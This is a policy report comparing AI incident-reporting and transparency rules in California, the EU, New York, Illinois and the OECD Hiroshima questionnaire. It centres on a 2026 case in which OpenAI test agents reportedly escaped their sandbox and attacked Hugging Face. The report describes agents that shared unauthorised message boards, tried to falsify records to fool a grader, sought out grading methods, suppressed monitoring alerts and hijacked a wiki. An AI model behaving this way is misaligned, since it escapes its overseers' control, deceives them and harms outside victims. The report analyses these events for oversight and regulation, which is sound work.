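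SB 53 does not specifically require developers to publish errors like these. Signatories of the EU Code must describe the limitations of their mitigations to the AI Office rather than to the public. Companies that admit mistakes may therefore look worse than companies that made the same mistakes but kept quiet. Readers can conclude that a company reporting fewer errors is safer only if both companies looked for the same errors and had to disclose what they found.

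## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the duty to report it

A developer can keep a training error to itself, but if its models attack another company, the victim may disclose the attack first. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with its cyber classifiers switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without any human telling them to. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

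### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as injury from a loss of control or a catastrophe on the scale set in the laws. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth kind, which has three conditions, could apply.

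The first is that the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside investigation later found that many had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and some had succeeded on a small scale. They were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to read those records. A regulator would have to decide whether deceiving a developer's grader counts as deceiving the developer.

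The deception must also occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests in describing it as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking against assigned targets, not escape or deception. The exclusion fits an earlier case at Anthropic better, because a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

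The last condition, that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. The attack was the kind of behaviour that SB 53 covers, but a catastrophic risk must also involve mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The company is the first to judge whether a break-in with modest losses makes such a disaster more likely.

California officials decided that the event did not qualify. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither statement identified which condition was missing. The evidence of deception came out 16 days after the hearing. This supports Arnold and Llerena's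 main objection, that proof of deception should not be a condition for reporting because officials need reports to find out whether a model deceived anyone.

New York's and Illinois's rules would probably lead to the same argument once they take effect. Companies will have less time to investigate before deciding whether to report, and different officials will interpret the same words. A developer could therefore report an event in one state but not in another.

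### The definition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the definition but deals only with high-risk AI systems, not with the separate duty on developers of the most capable models.

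The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a deadline for those developers to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The duty does not depend on injury or a minimum loss, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. The attack on Hugging Face easily fits this description, which largely explains the difference from California.

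European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the break-in before going public, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. They said Anthropic, which had just disclosed three break-ins by its own models, had also told them before going public. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally, so the first notice was probably not a complete incident report.

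It is less clear that the law required OpenAI to give notice. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and ties the reporting duty to market access. OpenAI had no plans to sell the research model behind most of the attack. However, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, also promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. A case involving only an unreleased model would be a better test of the exemption.

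### Deadlines, and which reports the public sees

The deadlines, which METR sets out in its guide to these laws, differ as much as the definitions:

| | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
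| Due date for this attack, if it qualified and the clock started on 21 July | 5 August | 24 July | 26 July |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New York: Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

OpenAI probably met the EU's five-day limit, since it told the Commission before its public statement of 21 July. That depends, though, on when it first realised its models were involved.

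None of these reports automatically becomes public. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the California Legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The office may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report to California, but no such rule exists yet. CNA explains that public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and that every state has a law on breaches of personal data. If neither kind of rule applies, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

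Confidential reports also make it hard to see whether companies comply. OpenAI filed an EU incident report on a separate event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. A spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when the Commission received it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after journalists found the wiki. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

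### The Commission's incident form

The EU has a standard form for reporting serious incidents but none for the EU Model Report. The Commission published the incident form on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Its fields follow nine items in the Code of Practice.

OpenAI's completed form, if there is one, is not public. But much of it can be filled in from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation:

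| Field | What public sources show for the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Tests began on 7 July and the attack wound down on 12–13 July; related activity began in May |
| 2. Harm and victims | Agents reached private databases and repositories at Hugging Face, and parts of OpenAI's own research systems |
| 3. Chain of events | METR gives a day-by-day account |
| 4. Model involved | An internal research model (about 95 per cent of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 per cent) |
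| 5. Evidence available | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another |
| 6. Company's response | Tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention |
| 7. Advice to authorities | Nothing public addressed to the AI Office; OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 8. Root cause | Partly known: many tasks were impossible to solve as intended, but METR did not study how training had shaped the behaviour |
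| 9. Related patterns, including near misses | Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May |

Even the answer to the form's first field depends on how the incident is defined. If it started in July, it lasted about a week, but if it started in May, it went on for two months before the company stopped it.

The initial report covers fields 1 to 7, and the company notes anything it doesn't know yet. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final version, including the last two fields, within 60 days of resolving it. Officials therefore learn of the incident before the full analysis is finished. The American states require little more than a date and a short summary, according to Arnold and Llerena.

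The form has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that one would expect it. An official comparing two companies could therefore mistake an initial report for the result of a thin investigation. Companies also answer in their own words and match the level of detail to the incident's severity, but the Code provides no common scale for severity. The AI Office can easily see which questions a company left blank, but it would have trouble ranking two incidents by seriousness.

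Near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not, appear only in field 9, and only if they are connected to an actual incident. If OpenAI had noticed the message boards in May and shut them down before anyone outside was affected, it would have learned much the same lesson about its test environment, but no European rule would clearly have required a report.

### What the voluntary investigation added

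OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published their report on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was graded, having already worked out a way to generate the answers. This corrected a common explanation, also given in OpenAI's first account, that they broke in to find the answers. Protecting the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive.

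ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents facing an impossible task were the most likely to look for ways to cheat, which matters to any developer that uses the same test.

The investigators' results depended heavily on what OpenAI let them see. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and for the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied a much larger set. Three people spent six days there in total. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

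OpenAI also limited what the investigators could study. It chose the dates the study covered, which excluded the activity in May and the continued compromise of its own systems after 13 July. The seven agreed questions were about the agents' behaviour, not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach went, or how well the company investigated and fixed it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the report was good but left open what OpenAI had known and when.

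OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions without saying so in the report. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits that it valued at about $400,000. The investigators acknowledged worrying that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Investigators would have less reason to worry about this if the law required companies to give them access.

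### The case for compulsory investigation

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, argues for such a duty. The EU's rules produced a notification in this case and California's did not, but neither set of rules requires an independent investigation of a serious incident. Nor do the EU's rules require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI makes seven recommendations:

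- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share what they learn.

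The second recommendation would remove the doubt about unreleased models in Europe. Tracing agents matters because a victim may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it before it knew whose agent it was.

Near misses are harder to define than harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents but notes that, as of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. If a reporting rule were too broad, companies might have to report every test in which a model tried something it shouldn't. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring short reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones only for the worst. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

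Independent investigations would be slower and more expensive. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry into root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months. METR suggests publishing basic facts first, much as the EU's staged reports give officials the basics early.

### California's lawsuit and the price of candour

The attorney general's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, has revealed information that the reporting rules did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, readers who knew only about the Hugging Face break-in would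 have had a very incomplete picture.

California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. It accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, and alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

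In the suit, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI kept that question out of METR's investigation. Unlike METR, a court can order OpenAI to produce evidence about it.

But the complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October admission that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that searching less thoroughly for problems and publishing less is safer. Under the EU's Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not guarantee immunity. GovAI's proposed legal protection would go further, but could shield a company from the consequences of careless testing if it were too broad. A narrower version might bar the state from using a promptly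 filed report as evidence but let it prove the same conduct by other means.

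## The Hiroshima reporting framework: one questionnaire for many countries

California, the EU and South Korea each set their own rules for what developers must report and to whom. The Hiroshima questionnaire was an attempt to ask companies in many countries the same questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, collects and publishes the answers. Companies take part voluntarily, and nobody checks whether their answers are true.

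### From a code of conduct to 39 questions

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the questionnaire to the G7 summit in May 2023, where governments began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

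A company could endorse the code without showing how it was applying it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the ministers therefore promised to develop ways of monitoring this, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire. It tested the draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, and launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

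That version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The first two sections, with 16 questions, cover how an organisation identifies and manages risks and protects its information. The other five cover public documentation, governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and the use of AI for social benefit. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking belong mainly under question 1c, which covers how the organisation decides whether a model is fit to leave development. Only one question has a yes-or-no answer, and the rest are open-ended with no page limit.

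The result is an organisation-level report, closer in purpose to a safety framework than to a system card. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers.

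The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report, but someone else would usually have to discover the problem first. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* objects that an organisation can give false answers to the questionnaire because nobody evaluates them. The article proposes that governments make filing compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. This would increase the number of reports, but a company that had to file could still write very little.

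### Who may file

To file a report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD), or has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. China does not appear to meet any of these conditions, so Chinese developers are probably ineligible, and none has filed.

The rule also excludes companies from some countries that support the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries in January 2026, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, although three are EU members whose companies may qualify through the EU. The Emirati developer G42 is therefore probably ineligible. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the questionnaire to companies from every supporting country, which would probably let in G42 but not Alibaba or DeepSeek.

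### What the first 24 reports contained

Bogen and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. They also received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the questionnaire, worked at large AI companies or represented civil society. They found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses may not represent the field. Their findings about the reports are more reliable, and others can check them against the published texts. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had filed reports, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out.

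The 24 organisations included OpenAI, telephone companies, consultancies with fewer than ten staff and a South Korean school. Nine were Japanese and seven were American. Their reports were between 9 and 60 pages long, but length was no guide to how much a report contained about frontier risks. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28, the school's at 14 and Anthropic's at 10. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed 43 pages even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

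The organisations also had different ideas of what they were supposed to describe. Thirteen wrote about their practices as a whole, ten mixed this with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about a specific model. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. The others combined these perspectives or took another. "Our testing" could therefore mean tests of a new model in one report and tests of a product built on somebody else's model in another.

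Bogen and colleagues found few numbers in the reports. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, so readers often couldn't tell whether a safeguard existed. A third of the reports relied heavily on links, and some gave a link in place of an answer.

Some of this vagueness came from the questions. Many amounted to "does your organisation do this?", so a company could answer them fully by saying that it did. Others combined several questions: 1e covers the use of risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents, and rewards for people who disclose weaknesses, so a company could write at length about one and skip another.

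Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, even though they had more staff to write the answers. The heavily scrutinized companies already published system cards and policies, and they pointed readers to those.

### Two answers on risk testing

OpenAI and Anthropic filed their first reports on the same day, 15 April 2025. In answer to question 1c, OpenAI wrote five paragraphs and Anthropic wrote one sentence:

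| | OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) | Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) by people and by automated systems | A pointer to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages |
| Outside testers | A network of experts, the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo | None named in the answer |
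| Example | GPT-4o: more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries | None |
| Results | None, but links to two system cards | None |
| What result would hold a model back | Not stated | Not stated |

A reader who read only the OECD's site would learn that OpenAI used outside testers but would learn nothing about Anthropic. The table compares how much the two companies chose to write, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested more carefully. OpenAI's figures give the size of a testing exercise, not its findings, and they concern GPT-4o, which had come out 11 months earlier.

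Following the links helps a little. A version of Anthropic's hub describes outside evaluations by several organisations, including the British and American institutes, so both companies had worked with both governments. But to compare what the testers did, readers still need the system cards, which they could have opened without the questionnaire and which have the problems that Reed and colleagues found when they graded three of them.

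Anthropic had a reasonable case for answering with links, since copying the same text into several documents takes time and the copies go out of date. However, a link does not preserve what the company said on a given day. Most of Anthropic's answers refer to its *Voluntary Commitments* page, which has since changed and now describes how the company complies with SB 53, a law California's governor signed five months after Anthropic filed its report.

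OpenAI's written answers, by contrast, stay on the record. Under question 1a, the company stated that a model rated "Critical" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI develops it further. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. A reader can compare the two dated statements and ask when the safeguards were ready. A fixed copy of the earlier commitment is useful because a company may have changed its own framework in between.

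Readers can directly compare only the answers to question 1d, on whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks. Both companies answered "yes".

### Does a flexible form defeat its purpose?

The OECD wanted the questionnaire to "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures", and it wanted many kinds of organisation to take part. The main argument for open questions is that these organisations have little in common. A telephone company that buys its models cannot describe how someone else trained them, and it might have to give irrelevant or misleading answers on a form with fixed choices. Small organisations can also benefit from writing a report that reveals nothing important to outsiders, because they may discover that nobody is responsible for some risk.

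Business at OECD, a group that represents companies at the OECD, supports the questionnaire in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) as a common format that can make comparison easier. It also supports letting each organisation decide what information to share. The first 24 reports suggest that these aims conflict. If each company decides whether to describe a model or a policy, and in how much detail, common headings do little to make the reports comparable.

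Flexibility may not have helped participation as much as its supporters expected. People told Bogen and colleagues that open questions could discourage companies from reporting, because staff had to spend time deciding what to include. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the questionnaire later submitted a report.

Companies' incentives make the problem harder to solve. A careful company gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot tell it from a careless one, so it has a reason to want a stricter questionnaire. Companies with weak practices have a reason to resist this change, and because reporting is voluntary, they can decline to take part.

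Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese and four of them American. Bogen and colleagues report that participants objected when the researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports. There is a fair case for the objection, because no single scale would make sense for both a school and OpenAI, and a score based on unverified text would reward good writing. Companies that expected low marks would also have a self-interested reason to object.

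These arguments against a league table are much weaker as arguments against asking frontier developers for the same facts in the same form. Anthropic and OpenAI do similar work, and both could state how many outside groups tested their latest model and for how long. A telephone company could skip that question. Most of the conflict between flexibility and comparison arises because the OECD gave one form to organisations that do very different things.

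### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reported in 2025 that participants in the first round had already suggested separate modules for different roles and structured answers such as drop-down menus. The OECD also wanted more participants. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French business publication Alliancy, calls the first year's 25 reports modest for a G7 project.

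The OECD (2026) launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in Paris on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has 31 numbered questions, most of them with follow-ups. Organisations first state which of three roles they have, choosing one or more of model developer, application developer (which builds products on models) and deployer. Labels on each question show the roles for which the OECD recommends it. Twenty-one questions are labelled for all three roles, and only one, on the sources of training data, is meant mainly for model developers. The framework has no separate set of questions for frontier companies.

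The larger change is in the form of the answers. Question 2, on how an organisation finds and evaluates risks, now lists 17 practices to tick, plus "other". The practices include internal red teaming, red teaming by independent outsiders, public benchmarks, impact assessments, and checks for risks from AI agents. A separate yes-or-no question covers whether a national AI safety or security institute took part. The organisation then describes in its own words who decides whether to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place.

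Some of the new questions suit frontier developers better than the old ones did. An organisation that ticks a box to say it has set thresholds for dangerous capabilities must then explain at what point it would consider a severe risk unreasonable. Another list covers security during testing, including isolated environments and limits on internet access. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, such as whether people can interrupt them and whether the organisation logs what they do.

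Version 2.0 mixes structured and open questions and gives guidance by role, as Bogen and colleagues recommended in January. It does less to meet their requests for quantitative measurements and for information on whether anyone has independently audited parts of a report. It has a field for "tools used / metrics used", but the instructions are to name the metrics, not to give the scores. An organisation can report that outsiders tested its models, but there is no question about whether an outsider has checked the report itself. The OECD still does not verify submissions.

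Companies that already report in Europe can reuse some of their work. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and its Code of Practice, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* summarises the results. Some 80 per cent of the questions touch on subjects covered by the EU's rules, and 58 per cent of those align strongly or partially with the rules, which works out to about 46 per cent of all the questions. However, the questionnaire is not a public version of the EU Model Report, which contains test results for a particular model.

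### The first results from version 2.0

The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026 and published its first analysis on 23 November. In *Inside AI risk management*, OECD staff argue that practices are now easier to compare because readers can see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

A follow-up on 1 December, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, shows what such counts look like. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Among those 26:

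- 20 (77 per cent) report specific practices for identifying risks from agents;
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's life;
- 8 (31 per cent) describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach.

Nobody could have produced the first figure quickly from the 2025 reports. The third may be the most useful, because an agent's danger depends heavily on what it can access, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The drop from 20 to 8 also suggests that a reported practice often covers less than it seems to, though some organisations may assess the whole system without having mentioned it.

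These percentages mostly reflect other organisations, because frontier developers were a small minority. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and where nobody had filed the year before. One of the nine was from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Each of the 26 organisations with agents counts equally, so the 77 per cent would fall to 73 whether OpenAI or a consultancy with five employees abandoned its checks on agents.

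Changes over time will be hard to interpret for the same reason. Of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025, nine had not filed again by the end of November 2026, more than a year later. If next year's figure is higher, organisations may have improved, or different ones may have answered. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same problem.

### Which frontier developers filed

The OECD's list of reports, as it stood on 30 November 2026, includes several of the leading American developers but is missing others:

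| Developer | Country | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Apparently |
| Amazon | US | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Canada | No | Yes |
| Mistral | France | No | No |
| Meta, xAI | US | No | No |
| NAVER | South Korea | No | No |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | No | No, and probably ineligible |
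| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | China | No | No, and probably ineligible |

Amazon and Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May to complete the new version. They may still do so, since the OECD will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

Most of the developers that did not file are those the public knows least about. Meta, Mistral and xAI all scored below average in the 2025 transparency index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already publish long cards, so their answers add less. The filings are even less useful for comparing countries. Every frontier developer that filed in 2026 is American except Cohere, and the questionnaire cannot help readers compare American and Chinese developers if only the Americans may answer it.

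The timing also limits how much readers can learn from the reports about current models. Anthropic's 2026 report covers the second quarter of the year. Since then the company has released two new versions of its leading model and disclosed that its models broke into other organisations' systems. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to events such as a large jump in capability or a serious incident. An annual report is adequate for things that change slowly, such as who sits on a safety committee.

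### Comparable, or only countable

A tick shows that a company says it does something. Two ticks are comparable only if the companies mean roughly the same thing by them. The OECD defines red teaming in a footnote as imitating an adversary's attack, but sets no minimum amount of testing. A company would get the same tick for an afternoon's work by two contractors as for an exercise like OpenAI's for GPT-4o, which involved more than 100 outsiders over several months.

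Some questions let organisations tick a box on very narrow grounds. In question 15A, organisations mark what they publish about "any of your AI products", and one option is a summary of safety test results. A developer that published a detailed card for one model and nothing for the next could truthfully tick that box.

A blank box is ambiguous too, because the organisation may not follow the practice, may consider it irrelevant, or may have preferred to explain itself in the text. The OECD expressly allows this last option for the list on testing security. The totals for such questions therefore show, at best, the minimum number of organisations that follow each practice.

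A tick also doesn't show that a safeguard works. One option on the security list is "network isolation from external access". OpenAI could have ticked it in good faith for the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A reader would have needed to know whether anyone had tried to break the isolation, and what the result was.

The best argument for combining free text with tick-boxes is that the free text can supply such details. A customer choosing between suppliers could find every company that claims to use independent red teaming and then read how each one does it, which is better than searching through 24 essays. But the comparison would still depend on what each company chose to write, as it did in 2025, and on whether it is true.

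Tick-box answers are most comparable when the question is narrow and somebody outside the company knows the answer. The question about national institutes nearly meets both conditions, since an institute could confirm or deny that it took part, but it covers the whole organisation rather than each model. Anthropic could answer "yes" because of its earlier work with Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. If developers had to answer for each new model, and name the institute and the dates of its access, readers could compare the answers across companies and countries without interpreting prose.

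## Proposals for a common reporting format

The Hiroshima questionnaire does not change any country's binding rules, and those rules differ even on which models need a report. Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases two language models in California, the European Union and South Korea on the same day. It used 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the larger model and 5 × 10^25 to train the smaller one, which it built from scratch. It has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

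| | California | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due for the larger model | Transparency report, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | EU Model Report, with test methods, results and reasons for accepting the risk | Results of the company's work to identify, assess and reduce risks, if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could do widespread, serious harm |
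| Due for the smaller model | No report | EU Model Report, with lighter duties if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" | No report |
| Recipient | The public | AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| When | At or before release | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim version | After the company has done the work |
| What the public sees | The report, with redactions | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Nothing, unless the company or the ministry chooses to publish |

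The table omits incident reports, reports on internal use and general duties such as the EU's summary of training data.

The EU's extra duties start at 10^25 operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. The smaller model is at five times the European threshold but only half the Californian and South Korean ones. The company files at most four documents, and only California's has to be public. Only the AI Office receives a report on both models.

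This matters most if the company trained the smaller model with newer and more efficient methods. The smaller model could then be the more dangerous of the two, and California and South Korea still wouldn't require a report on it.

### Seven obstacles to comparison

| Obstacle | In the example | What a common form could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only the EU covers the smaller model | Nothing, since governments decide which models to cover |
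| Definition of risk | The EU counts large-scale manipulation, while California counts only disasters above a set size | Give each risk its own line, so that readers can see which ones the company left out |
| Unit of reporting | California and the EU want a report on a model, South Korea on a system, which may include filters | Identify the exact version and safeguards behind each result |
| Recipient | The public, a European regulator and a Korean ministry | Make the documents match, but not open them to anyone new |
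| Timing | The company updates its European report after release, but California's report can stay as it was on release day | Date every result |
| Redaction | The company may remove trade secrets in California but almost nothing in the version for the AI Office | Mark each gap and the reason for it |
| Test method | The company chooses most of its own tests everywhere | Record how the company ran each test |

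A common format can largely solve the problems of unit and timing, because readers only need to know what a result describes and when the company obtained it. It cannot solve the problem of scope, and it can do little about recipients, because standardising a report does not give access to people who are not allowed to read it.

A common format would only partly resolve differences in how jurisdictions define risk. Suppose a company finds that its model is good at running influence campaigns, which it has to report to the EU AI Office but not in California. A line in the California report marked "manipulation: not reported" would make the omission visible, but only legislators could require the company to fill it in.

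Comparing results also requires agreement on the test methods themselves. If one company used the easier format of a virology test and a competitor used the harder one, a common form would let readers see that the two scores aren't comparable. To compare the models, someone would have to run the same test on both in the same way.

### How the problem looked in 2024

In 2024, Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight American, British, European and multilateral frameworks. The paper was written for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Howell and Ifayemi found few serious conflicts over documentation, mainly because none of the frameworks gave much detail about what developers should write. They expected conflicts to appear once the EU and the G7 added more detail.

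The first recommendation was that governments agree on thresholds, because documentation rules are hard to align if they cover different models. But the EU kept a threshold of 10^25 operations, while California and South Korea chose 10^26. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the eight frameworks, President Biden's executive order on AI.

Howell and Ifayemi also distinguish two aims that proposals for a common format often combine: making it easier for companies to comply with several sets of rules, and letting auditors, researchers and civil society compare models across borders. They consider the second more important, but a common format could achieve only the first. If three regulators accepted the same confidential file, the company in the example would save a great deal of work without the public learning anything more.

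### A standard summary inside the EU's report

Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, proposes adding a standard summary of the company's evaluations to every EU Model Report, the most detailed document in the table. The summary would give the model version, how much access the evaluators had, how they elicited the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough for its own purposes without ordering another one.

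Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wants similar disclosure for red teaming, covering who attacked the model, for how long, with what access and under what constraints. Regulators would only have to agree on what an evaluation report must contain for an official in another country to understand it. That should be much easier to negotiate than a shared safety standard or an agreement to accept one another's decisions.

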